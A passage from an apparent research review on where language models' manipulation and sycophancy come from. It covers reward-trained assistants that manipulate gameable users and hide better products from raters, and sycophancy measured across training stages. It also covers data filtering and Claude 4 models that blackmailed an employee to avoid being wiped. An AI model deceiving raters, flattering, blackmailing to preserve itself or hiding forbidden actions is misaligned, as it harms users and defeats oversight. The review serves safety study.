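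Wen and colleagues found that their model invented evidence for its answers both before and after RLHF. The invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before RLHF and became more convincing afterward. In the study of user feedback, the model already agreed too readily with users' political views before training.

But none of these "before" measurements was taken straight after pretraining. *Machine Bullshit* calls its starting models base models, yet the pre-RLHF replies it prints read like a polite chat assistant's ("I'd be happy to help you with that!"). They probably came from Meta's finished chat models, although the paper doesn't specify the version. If so, earlier training on human approval might account for part of the 20.9%. Wen and colleagues started with a true base model, but they tested it only after supervised fine-tuning on people's arguments, which could have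 taught it to present evidence even when it had none.

The targeting of gameable users is the best evidence for discovery. The original model was almost entirely harmless in the therapy chats, and nothing suggests that it sorted users in this way. The rule about whom to manipulate seems to have come from the reward rather than from stories about swindlers who look for gullible victims. The descriptions of gameable users often implied that they were gullible, but the researchers found the same targeting when the descriptions didn't.

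The model had presumably already learned from earlier training how people encourage each other to take drugs or put off a trip, and it learned from the feedback when to do so. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only strengthen replies that the model happens to produce, so the original model must occasionally have produced something slightly more encouraging than usual. Repeated rounds could then build on these small differences until the advice was extreme.

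None of these experiments fully shows that training redirects manipulation from buyers to raters, because none measures manipulation of each group separately. In the shop, the same simulated customer was both buyer and rater, so manipulating one meant manipulating the other. A developer whose raters aren't customers could measure both kinds of manipulation after each stage of training.

### What changes when raters know more

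If the problem is that raters can't check what the assistant says, developers could give them more information. *RLHS* tests a version of this called hindsight simulation. After each conversation, the simulated customer decides what to buy, a model simulates the outcome, and the customer learns whether the product has the required feature. The customer compares the two assistants only after learning this.

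This works because the simulated outcome comes from the list of features, not from the conversation. The assistant can still raise the customer's hopes, but it can no longer influence what the customer finds out. Even an imperfect simulation helps. When the small Llama 2 model behind the assistant also simulated the outcomes, the trained assistant's customers had an average purchase score of 0.12, compared with −0.71 after ordinary training.

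Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two Llama 3 assistants. Participants rated the service twice, before and after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
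| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two assistants apart at the end of the chat, when developers usually collect ratings, but they could once they knew what they had bought. This is fairly direct evidence that the harm came from the timing of the feedback, although the purchases were imaginary, the replies were written in advance and there were only ten scenarios.

Extra information helps less when it covers only part of what matters. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the Llama 2 assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that it had adjustable racks, and saw no reason for regret. The simulation revealed only the features of the product the customer chose, so the assistant could omit a better one without the customer finding out.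 The booking assistant's change from lying to discouragement followed the same pattern, because the filter caught the lies but missed much of the steering.

Hindsight also helps only when someone can check the outcome. A buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but a user can't check in the same way whether the assistant was right to agree with their politics. For questions like that, developers could use raters who didn't write the prompt. They could also replace some human ratings with written rules or supervision by other models, which Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports. But those raters and models have their own biases, which the model being trained could learn to exploit in the same way.

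## Do models learn to flatter in pretraining or afterwards?

None of those experiments measured a model straight after pretraining, so they can't show how much of the pleasing behaviour was there before anyone rewarded it. Several other teams have since measured sycophancy in open models at each stage from base model to finished assistant, which makes it the best traced of the influence tactics.

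### A dispute over base models

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models agree with their users even before any training on human preferences (RLHF). In one test, a user says she is a language processing researcher who disagrees with a claim about her field, then asks whether the model agrees with the claim. Anthropic's models strongly tended to side with the user. Larger models did so more, and the amount of RLHF made little difference, even among models that had none. Perez and colleagues suggested that this happens because internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views, for example on Reddit.

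This surprised the blogger nostalgebraist (2023), who replied in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size* that a base model has no obvious reason to expect an unknown assistant to share the user's opinions. On the same kind of test, OpenAI's base model davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time and its replacement, davinci-002, 53.5%, where 50% would mean no tendency either way. An OpenAI researcher added that the base version of GPT-4 did so 56.7% of the time. Only some later models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, were clearly sycophantic.

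Readers looked for an explanation in the replies to the post. Neither counting the answers differently nor ending the prompt the way Anthropic had made much difference. Perez ruled out the idea that Anthropic's base models had already learned to imitate a polite assistant. One reader pointed out that people agree with each other on some websites and argue on others, so a base model's answer should depend heavily on the prompt.

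The result also depends on the test. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tracked a 52-billion-parameter model that Perez and colleagues had also studied. Reinforcement learning made the model more sycophantic in its feedback on users' work and in its answers to questions, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes.

### Before and after preference training

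*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran three tests on every major checkpoint of the open models SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3.

- SycEval asks questions about mathematics and medicine. When the model answers correctly, a simulated user disputes the answer with increasingly elaborate arguments, the last of which cites sources. The score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer.
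- The opinion test is the one from Perez and colleagues, so 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT asks for personal advice, and includes posts by people whom a Reddit forum judged to have behaved badly. The score reflects how often the model validates the user, avoids giving direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
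| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
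| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After SFT, each model had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On ELEPHANT, nearly all of the increase came before preference training, and SFT usually contributed the most.

The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of preference training because it includes agreement that the base model already showed. On the opinion test, Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points came from preference training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on the same test, came from the final round of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which have no obvious connection with users' opinions.

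Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They extracted a sycophancy direction from each finished model, much as others have done for persona vectors, and measured how strongly samples from each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but the developers had used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. In each model's data, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

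This evidence is weaker than the test scores. The highest-scoring examples often contained words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful tone. Preference training also relies on the difference between two answers, and the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones in all three models' data.

Raters' preferences may also have influenced the models indirectly. Much of the SFT data came from commercial chat models, which had already been through preference training. If those models flattered users because raters liked it, models trained on their answers would learn to flatter too, and in the tests this would look like an effect of SFT.

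### Preferences that no person expressed

Preference training had a large effect in at least one case. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 a thousand multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 32% of the time after preference training (DPO).

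No rater had rewarded Olmo 3 for giving in when challenged. In about half of its preference pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a tiny Qwen3 model. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely to give in. When Blank and colleagues retrained Olmo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

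The preference data contained no example of an assistant wrongly giving in. The user corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and in those both the preferred and the rejected answer did what the user asked. Across the whole dataset, preferred answers were also no more likely to agree with the user than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). The student model picked up its teacher's habit from answers that didn't display it, which is a different route from the rater bias described earlier.

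Tülu 3's developers had a GPT model choose between answers from a wide range of models, and training on these pairs with DPO slightly reduced Tülu 3's sycophancy rate. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt the pairs with the two Qwen3 models, the rate more than doubled. Whether preference training causes sycophancy therefore depends on which models wrote the preferred and rejected answers, which a developer may choose for other reasons.

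### Why counts of changed answers mislead

SycEval and the test by Blank and colleagues both count how often a model changes its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that such a count mixes how strongly the user's claim affects the model with how sure the model was to begin with. They separate the two by measuring the probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice options with and without a user's suggestion.

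gap = ln p(the model's own answer) − ln p(the suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The gap is how far ahead the model's own answer is, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose the right answer is C and the user says, "I think the answer is B." The figures below are invented.

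| | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of C and B, no suggestion | 60% and 20% | 97% and 1% |
| Gap | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Push from the suggestion | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Gap that remains | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Answer given | B | C |

The suggestion affected the assistant more than the base model, multiplying the odds of B against C by about 20 rather than about 7. But the assistant had given C such a high probability that C remained its answer, so it would appear less sycophantic than the base model if we counted only changed answers.

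Yao and colleagues found that post-training made the typical gap between a model's first and second choices 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. When the user's claim came before the question, post-trained models changed their answers less often than their base models did, although the claim pushed them at least as strongly. A large gap would also make it harder for a user to correct a model's wrong answer.

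*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger set of 56 models. On identical questions, wrong suggestions changed 23.3% of the base models' answers and 16.3% of their post-trained versions' answers. The improvement came almost entirely from greater confidence in the right answer, and relative to that confidence, the post-trained models were no harder to sway. The benefit also depended on model size, and some models with 4 billion parameters or fewer became much easier to mislead after post-training.

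### Following a claim and giving up an answer

Yao and colleagues used these measures on 13 checkpoints from the Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They tested for deference, where the model's first answer follows a claim in the prompt, and capitulation, where the model gives up an answer it has already stated because the user objects.

Every base model showed deference. The researchers tried 40 kinds of claim, attributed to sources such as the user, a professor, and a stranger who is nearly always wrong. The base models gave more weight to some sources than to others, and their post-trained versions ranked the sources in nearly the same order. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two claims, the same claim had the larger effect before and after post-training.

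In the base models, though, much of this effect came from a tendency to repeat a letter the model had just read, rather than from deference to anyone. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement. The user's or professor's opinion added a push of only about 1 beyond the effect of mentioning the letter. Post-training raised this added push to between 2 and 4 in the finished Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models and left it roughly unchanged in the Llama 3.1 family.

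The results for capitulation were very different. After the model answered correctly, the user wrote, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. The base models kept at least 80% of their answers at every level of confidence, except for Qwen2.5 on the answers it was less sure of. The finished assistants gave up more than half of the answers they were least sure of. Even among the fifth of answers they were most sure of, they gave up between 6% and 52%.

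The effect was stronger still when the user named an alternative. "I think the answer is B" changed between 12% and 52% of the post-trained models' correct answers when it came before the question, but between 61% and 100% when it came as a reply. When tested after each stage of post-training, Olmo 2 changed all of its most confident answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would keep its most confident answers more often. Qwen2.5's finished version did so, changing only about a quarter of them, so post-training doesn't have to produce this fault.

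SFT was enough to produce capitulation. Tülu 3 capitulated most after SFT and somewhat less after DPO, while Olmo 2's capitulation rate rose at every stage. These results agree with Yang and colleagues that SFT matters and with Blank and colleagues that the training recipe matters.

The finding that base models don't capitulate is less certain than the finding that they defer. It comes from three base models and excludes the Olmo 2 base model, which stopped answering with a letter once the user objected. Other researchers have found that some smaller base models abandon about half their answers when challenged in a similar way.

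### Instruction data inside pretraining

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) covers far more models than the other studies and starts earlier in training. It tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints came from 30 lineages, each of which is one path of training from pretraining to a released model.

Huang and Cai use 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The prompt asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai write the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same position, and they run each account once with each verdict. The user then states the opposite opinion, asks "Are you sure?" or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

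At the end of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, the model dropped the planted verdict 46% of the time after a neutral remark that applied no pressure. Huang and Cai therefore count only the additional changes that pressure causes, so a score of 0.24 means that the user's opposite opinion raised the rate of changed verdicts by 24 percentage points.

Olmo 3's score was 0.24 at the end of main pretraining. Mid-training added instructions and answers, and within 2,000 steps the score rose to 0.59. Post-training changed it by at most about 0.15, raising it in the version that reasons before answering and lowering it in the ordinary assistant. Olmo 3 apparently learned to yield when its developers added text in which an assistant does what a user asks, rather than from the flattery and sales talk in ordinary web text. Someone who tested only the base model and the finished assistant would miss this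 distinction. They would conclude that the model learned to yield in pretraining, which is formally correct because mid-training counts as part of pretraining.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues could use the persona vectors described earlier to steer Olmo 3 toward sycophancy from very early in pretraining, so the model could imitate a flatterer long before it had a strong habit of giving way in conversation. It seems to have learned what flattery looks like from ordinary text, and to go along with a user's opinion from the instruction data.

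Some of this pretraining text may also come from earlier assistants. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five base models and found that only Qwen2.5 followed misleading hints as readily as its chat version. They note that Qwen's developers had used older Qwen chat models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. They couldn't test whether this was the cause. If it was, Qwen2.5 picked up in pretraining a habit that the older models had acquired in post-training.

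The evidence suggests but doesn't establish that instruction data caused Olmo 3's jump. Mid-training changed several things at once, including the amount of mathematics and code. Huang and Cai also saw the jump only when they marked the speakers with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because the early checkpoints couldn't follow the official chat format well enough to test. Some of the increase might therefore have come from the model getting better at understanding dialogue.

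Some other lineages don't fit the pattern either. Apertus had instruction-style text in its pretraining data but scored only 0.10 as a base model, rising to 0.27 after SFT. K2-Horizon yielded from its first available checkpoint. The effect of instruction data can evidently vary widely with its content and when it is used in training.

### Which questions a model yields on

In most of the lineages, the base model already yielded a good deal. Post-training typically raised or lowered yielding by only 0.11, so on these averages it looks like a minor adjustment.

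The results differ for individual questions. Huang and Cai recorded how much each checkpoint yielded on each of the 240 accounts, then tested how well this pattern predicted the finished model's pattern, beyond what they could predict from the model's behaviour without pressure. Their measure is 0 if the earlier pattern adds nothing and 1 if it predicts the final one perfectly. The median for base models was 0.03. On Olmo 3's route to an ordinary assistant, the measure was 0.53 after SFT and 0.92 after DPO.

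Two assistants from the same base model can therefore have quite different weaknesses. Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant both come from the Llama 3.1 base model. On the peanut account, giving the models the opposite opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's assistant.

An auditor could use this to find the accounts on which the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 yields most, starting with the model's own DPO checkpoint. Of the accounts listed using that checkpoint, 90% would be correct, compared with about half if the auditor used a different assistant built from the same base model.

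In one exception, the developers of Olmo 3 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT. The base model's pattern then predicted the result much better, with scores between 0.33 and 0.94. The examples a model imitates during SFT seem to be what changes the pattern.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the old dispute disappears once deference, which is agreeing with an opinion in the prompt, is separated from capitulation, which is giving in when the user objects to an answer. Perez and colleagues measured deference, which base models do show to some degree. Studies that found sycophancy only in finished assistants often measured capitulation. During Olmo 3's mid-training, capitulation jumped while deference hardly changed.

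The number of options probably matters too. Huang and Cai allow only two verdicts, so an objection to "wrong" implies "acceptable". Yao and colleagues mostly used questions with four options, where an objection doesn't imply a particular alternative, and their base models gave in more on a dataset with two. This could explain part of the difference between the two papers' results for base models. The planted verdicts could also contribute, since a model may be quicker to drop an answer that it wouldn't have chosen itself.

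Base models are also hard to test fairly, because they continue a text without necessarily taking the assistant's role in it. Yang and colleagues had to filter out replies in which a base model invented further questions. Their high SycEval scores for base models also include any answers that would have changed without pressure. There could be many of these, since Huang and Cai found that 46% of answers changed after a neutral remark.

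Two studies still conflict on how easily base models are swayed. Gupta and colleagues report that four of their five base models almost never followed a misleading hint. For Llama 3.1, they counted 11 changed answers in the base model and about 5,950 in the chat version. Yao and colleagues tested the same Llama base model, also with multiple-choice questions and suggested answers, and found that it changed its answer readily. Gupta and colleagues compare numbers of changed answers, not rates, and count only questions that the model first got right, so a base model that seldom gave the right letter in their format would look resistant. This may not fully explain the conflict, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic's base models differed so much from OpenAI's.

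Differences between training recipes explain most of the remaining variation. On factual questions, DPO made Olmo 3 give in more often and Tülu 3 slightly less often. The effect of training can also depend on the subject, even within one model. The finished Olmo 3 assistant gave in less than its base model on moral accounts but more on factual claims, where the score rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

### From pleasing users to working on them

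In nearly all of these tests the user pressures the model, whereas a model that manipulates for an operator's benefit or for some goal of its own pressures the user. An assistant that abandons its answers at the first objection would be bad at selling, because it would also give in when a customer said they didn't need the product. A model that capitulates less could even sell more persistently. None of the studies gave a model anything to gain from what the user believed, so they provide no direct evidence about this kind of manipulation.

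Validating the user is closer to what a manipulator does, since sellers and swindlers also flatter people. Scores on ELEPHANT's measures of emotional validation rose sharply during SFT in all three models that Yang and colleagues tested. SFT may therefore give an assistant a warm manner that an operator could exploit, though using that warmth to sell something is a separate behavior.

The evidence from inside models is also a reason for caution. Gupta and colleagues found that even similar kinds of hint-following correspond to different directions in a model's activations. In Llama 3.1, the direction for following a user's suggested answer pointed partly away from the direction for sticking to an answer the prompt falsely attributed to the model. If two behaviors this similar don't share a mechanism, flattery and false urgency may not either. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, steering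 a model toward sycophancy didn't consistently make it try to persuade people.

The way habits spread between models probably does carry over from sycophancy to other tactics. Blank and colleagues' explanation for Olmo 3 isn't specific to sycophancy. If the teacher that writes the preferred answers also invents deadlines more often than the other teacher, the same training might pass that habit on, even if the data contains no sales emails. Researchers could test this by measuring false urgency in several pairs of teachers, training a student on each pair's answers to unrelated questions, and then asking the students to sell a pottery class.

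## Can the tactics be kept out by changing the training data?

If models pick up habits from their training data, developers might be able to prevent a habit by changing that data. They can remove manipulative text before pretraining, keep it but add labels or better examples, or use post-training to teach a model why manipulation is wrong. Each approach has worked in at least one experiment, but mostly on behaviour other than manipulation.

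### Filtering out dangerous biology

The best results for filtering come from research on biological weapons. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them without text on subjects such as how viruses become more infectious. They then tested the models on harmless questions whose answers are close to what someone building a weapon would need to know.

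The filter first checked each document for technical terms from a list that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed, and more than 90% did. For the main pretraining data, the researchers removed the rest, about 8% of documents. For mid-training, they also tried using a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

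The filtered models lost no measurable ability in other subjects. On the biology questions, they scored at chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this, whereas fine-tuning usually undoes post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one of the leading safeguards, but it restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

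We would expect slow relearning if an ability is absent and not just suppressed. But this protection is limited. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much for a determined attacker, and the filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found filtering much easier to undo. Glarou and Jaggi removed the fifth of a collection of educational web pages with the most medical content, then trained models of up to about a billion parameters on the rest. After further training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the largest model predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This is compatible with the biology result, because the models were smaller and predicting text is a different test from answering expert questions. Medicine also comes up all over the web, so a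 model can presumably learn some of it from the remaining pages.

Glarou and Jaggi got more protection by adding, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed pages. Restoring the model's predictions then took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many. The method also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep. For pressure selling, the closest subject would be honest selling.

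### Why a sales tactic is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well for behaviour as for facts. They tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a model that hasn't read them lacks that knowledge. They think a tendency to be abusive, or to go along with harmful requests, doesn't depend on precise knowledge.

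False urgency seems much more like abuse than virology. Ordinary text is full of people who hurry because of deadlines and sellers who want to sell, so a model could quite easily work out how to invent a deadline. It couldn't work out which mutations make a virus airborne by reading cookery blogs and film reviews.

Manipulation is also hard to filter out by its wording. "Only 2 spots left" may be true, and nothing on the page shows whether it is. A filter that removed every such line would remove honest theatre listings as well as fake offers. It would also have to catch the tactic in novels, memoirs and consumer advice.

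Even if the filter worked, an attacker could easily put the tactic back. The biology documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, so an attacker might struggle to assemble something similar, but pushy sales emails are easy to collect from a spam folder. The attacker might not need to retrain the model, because a single sentence in the prompt can explain what false urgency is.

Developers who want to keep out propaganda can filter by source and topic instead. *TildeOpen LLM* describes this approach for a 30-billion-parameter model of European languages. The developers blocked websites that the EU or national regulators had restricted, and others listed as known disinformation sources. They then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and removed those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

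The developers cut so broadly because Russian law punishes dissent on some of these subjects, which leaves mostly the state's view online. But a topic filter removes careful history essays along with war propaganda, and it leaves in manipulative advertisements for vitamins. The developers accept that they may have lost some cultural nuance.

They didn't measure whether the filter worked, because training a second model without it would have cost too much. They also ran no formal tests of safety or political bias, and they warn that the finished model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

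None of these projects filtered out manipulative rhetoric and then measured manipulation. *Deep Ignorance* ran this kind of experiment on biology, and TildeOpen filtered out something closer to manipulation but didn't test the result.

### Would an ignorant model recognize a scam?

A filter that removed every example of a tactic could also leave the model unable to warn people about it. If someone showed the model a fake message from their bank with a one-hour deadline and a request for a password, it might just help them reply.

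The closest experiment concerns toxic language, not fraud.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model on the same roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the training data.

The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it detected toxic statements and the more toxic text it wrote by default. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than the one trained on none, and kept more of their general ability. Beyond a certain amount, more 4chan text made the steered models worse again.

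Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as:

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length one, so E_i is the largest cosine similarity, ignoring its sign. If the direction for toxicity overlaps heavily with the one for slang, for example, steering away from toxicity also makes the model worse at handling slang. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the overlap for a rare pattern fell sharply when the training data included more examples of it.

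Something similar may be true of manipulation, in which case a model that has learned false urgency well would be easier to steer away from it. However, abuse is often visible in the wording, but urgency is false only if the deadline isn't real. The detection test also used hateful statements, not scams. The worry about fraud is plausible, but this experiment supports it only by analogy.

A filtered model could make up for some of its missing knowledge by looking things up. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use facts from the prompt, so a bank could give its assistant an up-to-date guide to scams. That would work less well for a general assistant, which would have to detect possible fraud before consulting the guide. The same guide could also help someone write a scam.

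### Keeping the text but labelling it

As a compromise, developers can label manipulative text rather than remove it. Suppose a developer puts "high pressure" or "low pressure" before every sales page in the pretraining data. The model learns to predict different text after each label, and the developer then supplies the "low pressure" label whenever customers use the model. The model still learns what pressure selling looks like and gets practice in telling it apart from honest selling.

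In 2023, Prabhumoye and colleagues proposed two methods of this type for toxicity, one of which adds a numerical toxicity score to the text. Li and colleagues compared both with their own combination of 4chan text and steering. They report that their combination reduced toxicity with less loss of general ability.

Labelling manipulative text would have the same problem as filtering it, because someone has to decide which deadlines are false. Labelling also only suppresses the tactic, so anyone who can change the label can still ask for the high-pressure version.

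### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Developers can also keep the bad text and add good examples. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model behaves better if its pretraining data describes AI systems that behave well. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One used ordinary web data, and another used the same data without most discussion of AI. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% AI-written documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which an AI makes good choices for one version and bad choices for the other.

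The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, on topics including deception, sycophancy and attempts to gain power. The researchers wrote documents to match the scenarios based on articles and held back those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
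|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the difference survived SFT and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the finished model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary data. Developers may not need to retrain from scratch, because adding the examples in only the last 1% or so of base-model training worked nearly as well. Adding them lowered scores on general benchmarks by two to four percentage points.

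The drop from 45% to 9% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had written an average of 2,815 good documents for each of those scenarios. The held-back scenarios partly address this problem, but the same model wrote both sets in the same style, so the trained model may have learned to recognize the kind of answer that AI safety researchers like. Choosing between two actions is also very different from writing a sales email. The added documents didn't protect the model against emergent misalignment.

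Some exposure to bad behaviour may help. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI surprisingly made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in post-training. Their documents about well-behaved AI also often show the AI considering a bad action and rejecting it, which filtered data would rarely include.

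Developers can add these documents without removing any sales talk from the training data. The documents change how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. This explanation is close to the persona selection account of post-training. By that logic, a developer worried about false urgency could add stories in which an AI shop assistant is tempted to invent a deadline and decides not to.

### Where Claude's blackmail came from

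Anthropic has trained its own models on similar documents, after they resorted to blackmail in tests. In one fictional scenario, an AI learns from a company's email that an employee is about to wipe the AI and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose him. Such a threat is coercion, not manipulation, under the definitions used earlier, but it raises much the same question about where the behavior came from.

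In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, either in safety training or in training for other skills. They concluded that it arose mainly because Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and had no examples of an AI using tools to act on its own. In an unfamiliar situation, the model apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories tend to do.

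Several results support this. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AI reduced the bad behaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Further reinforcement learning for harmlessness also reduced it, which is hard to reconcile with post-training having caused it.

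The researchers think Claude most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They didn't test this by pretraining the model again without science fiction, but Tice and colleagues saw an improvement from filtering out discussion of AI, which gives the explanation some support. If it is right, post-training didn't change the blackmail behaviour because it never covered the situation.

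### Which lessons carried over

Kutasov and colleagues then compared ways to fill the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
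| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone did surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped far more. The advice conversations were the most efficient, though they resembled the tests least, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. Their effect depended heavily on careful answers, which Claude had rewritten to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%.

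The advice training also carried over best to a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training on situations like the tests mostly improved behaviour on the tests themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had the newer training.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but the researchers used only tasks that rewarded harmlessness and don't claim that it would survive training that rewards bad behaviour. A model trained to win the approval of easily flattered users might well lose it.

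In a direct equivalent for sales, the owner of a pottery studio would ask whether to advertise "only 2 spots left" when there are ten. The assistant would explain why customers deserve the real number and help write an honest ad. Based on Anthropic's evidence, a few thousand conversations like this might work better than a much larger set of honest sales emails. However, Kutasov and colleagues didn't test sales, and they can't fully explain why their methods work.

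Anthropic's more recent statements are less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He added that Claude and other systems had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Despite the progress on blackmail, Anthropic has found new failures in simulated workplaces, such as agents that altered records or hid a code change.

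These findings are compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which also found that the most obvious kind of training generalized badly. The advice conversations were an exception, which the researchers found after trying many alternatives and checked against a limited set of tests.

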